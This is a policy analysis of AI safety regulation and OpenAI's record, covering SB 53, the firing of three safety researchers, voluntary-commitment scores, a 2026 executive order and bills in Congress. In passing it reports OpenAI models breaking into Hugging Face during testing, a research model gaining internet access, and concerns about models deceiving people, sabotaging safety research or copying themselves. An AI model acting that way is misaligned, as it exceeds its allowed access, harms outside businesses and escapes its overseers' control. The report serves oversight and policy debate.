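Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but building a dangerous AI model may be legal. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop staff who work on serious safety risks from reporting certain dangers. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act.

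Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects staff who report a danger only if it is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face might well not have met that threshold. But SB 53 also protects staff who report violations of the law itself, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reported that a company was ignoring its own framework would therefore be protected. Someone who reported in 2026 that OpenAI was neglecting the compute pledge would probably not be covered, unless the pledge was part of that framework. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to a journalist, as Piper's sources did.

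Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues favour the federal approach, partly because it would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

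### The dismissals of October 2026

In April 2024, a month before Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, he said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.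 Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what the three had shared or which rule they had broken.

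In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute that the rules were clear. They wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they had worked within the norms of the time, and that colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is". They also denied being the source of a leak to the press, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

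Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's explanation is true. The company has good reasons to guard the details of a cyberattack by its own models, and a sincere concern for safety doesn't entitle an employee to ignore security rules. But a company that wanted to get rid of awkward researchers could give the same explanation. SB 53 may not help the three much either, since METR is a private organisation, not one of the authorities to which the law protects disclosures.

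The case suggests that the 2024 reform made a difference. About a week after OpenAI fired them, the researchers criticised it publicly under their own names, which the old exit agreement would have forbidden. Current employees have more to lose by speaking out, and the outside evaluators OpenAI has since agreed to let in will need candid answers from employees who saw what happened to Korbak.

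## Whether OpenAI's record supports binding regulation

One company's broken promises would not show that a whole industry needs a law, so Marcus also needs evidence about other companies. The best evidence concerns a different set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed.

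They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of them independently marked every company on each. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83%. The average was 54%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual marks it reports work out at 17%.)

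OpenAI, the company Marcus held up as a warning, scored higher than all the others, which is awkward for him. But the scores don't quite measure what he was complaining about. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company therefore lost marks if it kept good security practices private, but kept its mark for publishing a good policy even if journalists found that it wasn't following the policy.

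Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the mark for advancing AI safety research, although its Superalignment team ended during the scoring period. Where a company's behaviour was contradictory, they gave it credit for the constructive part, so Leike's thread and the Fortune investigation could not count against OpenAI.

OpenAI failed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, so OpenAI's failure was common. Trust and safety teams also mostly handle product misuse, which was not Superalignment's job. Still, this pair of marks fits Marcus's complaint that a company can publish safety research without giving its safety staff what they need.

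Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* uses evidence that Wang and colleagues left out. It quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI, for example, paid outsiders to report bugs but excluded problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying.

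Weak follow-through therefore seems common, which supports Marcus's claim about the industry better than his own examples did. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) suggested as an explanation that OpenAI might simply be starting "to act like a normal company" as its valuation rose and regulation loomed.

The evidence doesn't show that a law would work better than voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues say there is little evidence yet for comparing voluntary and mandatory rules, and they could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They also fault the commitments' vague drafting and recommend precise promises that the public can check. A government could ask companies for such promises without passing a law.

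### Objections to regulation

Marcus rejects industry self-regulation in *Taming Silicon Valley*, writing that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The attorney Michael Rosen disagrees in *AI in the Crosshairs*, his review of the book for the Washington Free Beacon. He argues that industry associations can write better rules than governments, and he wants companies of different sizes and kinds to adopt guidelines rather than face a single mandate.

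The White House scores slightly support Rosen's view. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. But the members include some of the richest companies in the world, which have plenty of staff to write and publish policies, and Amazon and Meta had belonged for only about seven months when the scoring period ended. Rosen says that an association's guidelines can be enforceable, but he leaves the explanation to a forthcoming book. Unless an association can punish a member as important as OpenAI, its guidelines are still voluntary.

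Rosen also thinks the largest AI companies want regulation because it would lock in their lead. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year later. It also opposed California's next attempt, SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

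Rules can entrench big companies whether or not those companies want them to, because small competitors have less money to spend on compliance. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Regulatory capture is a harder objection, and Marcus accepts much of it. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The weakened law may still leave the public better off than if companies wrote all the rules. The danger is that people will trust a weak law more than they would trust a company.

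Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against a long halt that binds only American companies, but it has much less force against requiring a company to follow its own safety plan or report accidents.

### OpenAI's case against SB 1047

In August 2024 OpenAI argued that rules for advanced AI should come from the federal government, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued the developers.

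A company that operates in fifty states could fairly object to a different safety law in each, but Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, pointed out that no similar federal law was on the way. He told Marcus that OpenAI could have proposed amendments to the California bill months earlier, including one that would end the law once Congress passed something comparable. OpenAI also had not named any specific harm the bill would do. Marcus added that if the bill failed, the country would mostly be left with self-regulation.

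Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a federal equivalent, so Saunders had the stronger argument.

### What has become binding

OpenAI now has at least three sets of safety duties that someone outside the company can enforce.

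| Rule | What OpenAI must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead people about whether it does; report critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring | Keep a safety and security committee with power to require safeguards or stop a release | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
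| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of its most powerful models, secure them, and report serious incidents | The European Commission, which since August 2026 can demand information, restrict a model or fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tested SB 53 within weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

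OpenAI denied violating California's new AI safety law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company called the wording of the safeguard requirement "ambiguous" and said the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

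As in the dispute over the compute pledge, OpenAI defended itself with a reading of its own text that critics had not expected. This time, a court could decide who was right under SB 53, but the law also gives companies a reason to write vague plans. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a plan of your choice and being honest about it.

The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, which Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

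When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, SB 53 did less than many people expected. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

The restructuring terms gave the state another way to constrain OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, described them as a binding agreement. But OpenAI's own committee decides whether to stop a release, and the public cannot enforce the agreement. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wanted Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, could only urge him to "revisit his agreement", as one member did in an Economic Security Project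 press release.

The EU rules are the broadest of the three, and they provide some of the flexibility Rosen demands. The Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the duties. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge them.

California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety assurances, filed on 16 November 2026, relied on much older ideas. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and listed the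 reports and safeguards it had produced since the hack.

If Bonta wins a deception claim, a safety promise that no contract or AI law covers could still cost a company money. That would weaken Marcus's claim that nothing outside OpenAI made it keep its promises. A win might not make the compute pledge enforceable, because a state would have to show that the pledge misled people, and OpenAI would argue that it is keeping the pledge.

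Marcus welcomed Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which alleged that they had hidden ChatGPT's risks, but noted that states can file such suits only after the harm has happened. He wants the government to examine models before release. Such a review might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The Food and Drug Administration, his usual comparison, is therefore an imperfect guide, because a medicine is mostly harmless in the laboratory.

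### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

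An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after technology executives objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS expected the order to change little because most of the big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

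In *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, published eleven days after the order was signed, Marcus called it "fantastic" that Trump was encouraging tests before release. But he thought the order too weak because it dealt mainly with cybersecurity and "Companies can choose to ignore it, defeating the purpose of the order". Two months earlier, he had asked his readers whether they wanted Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that might enable a massive cyberattack.

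But the night before Marcus published his objection, the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which Altman said was at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, concluded that the framework was "voluntary" in name only.

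The Center is liberal and has many disagreements with Trump, but critics with different politics agreed with it. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order was really setting up compulsory approval, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get it. Zvi made the same prediction in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, warning developers that it would be unwise not to take part.

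Marcus was right that, under the order's text, a company could legally ignore the testing framework, but his critics were right that after June it had to consider what the government might do with its other powers. OpenAI's limited launch is the best evidence that this pressure worked, though it is not conclusive because OpenAI was already cooperating with the government on testing.

Marcus called the Commerce order hasty and arbitrary, and asked instead for oversight that was "technically well-informed" and proactive. The administration finished its framework in August but reportedly did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Without these, companies that could once break their promises now face demands that officials can change whenever they like.

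### OpenAI's pauses and the bills in Congress

OpenAI has also restrained itself when doing so delayed its own work. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. On 20 September, it paused a wider range of work after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

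The two pauses, which no law required, are the strongest evidence against a crude version of Marcus's view, in which a company never puts safety ahead of its products. Toner's argument about commercial pressure allows for them, since a company under pressure can still stop when the danger is obvious. But both pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI chose when to resume. California was also investigating OpenAI and served it with a subpoena on 29 September, during the second pause, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The company may have stopped purely out of caution, but the investigation gave it good reason to want to look careful.

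Members of Congress have proposed making outside control permanent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026, compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so the patchwork OpenAI complained about would remain.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to what Marcus asked for in 2023, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It best fits an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a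 laboratory and damaged another business. It also has a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.
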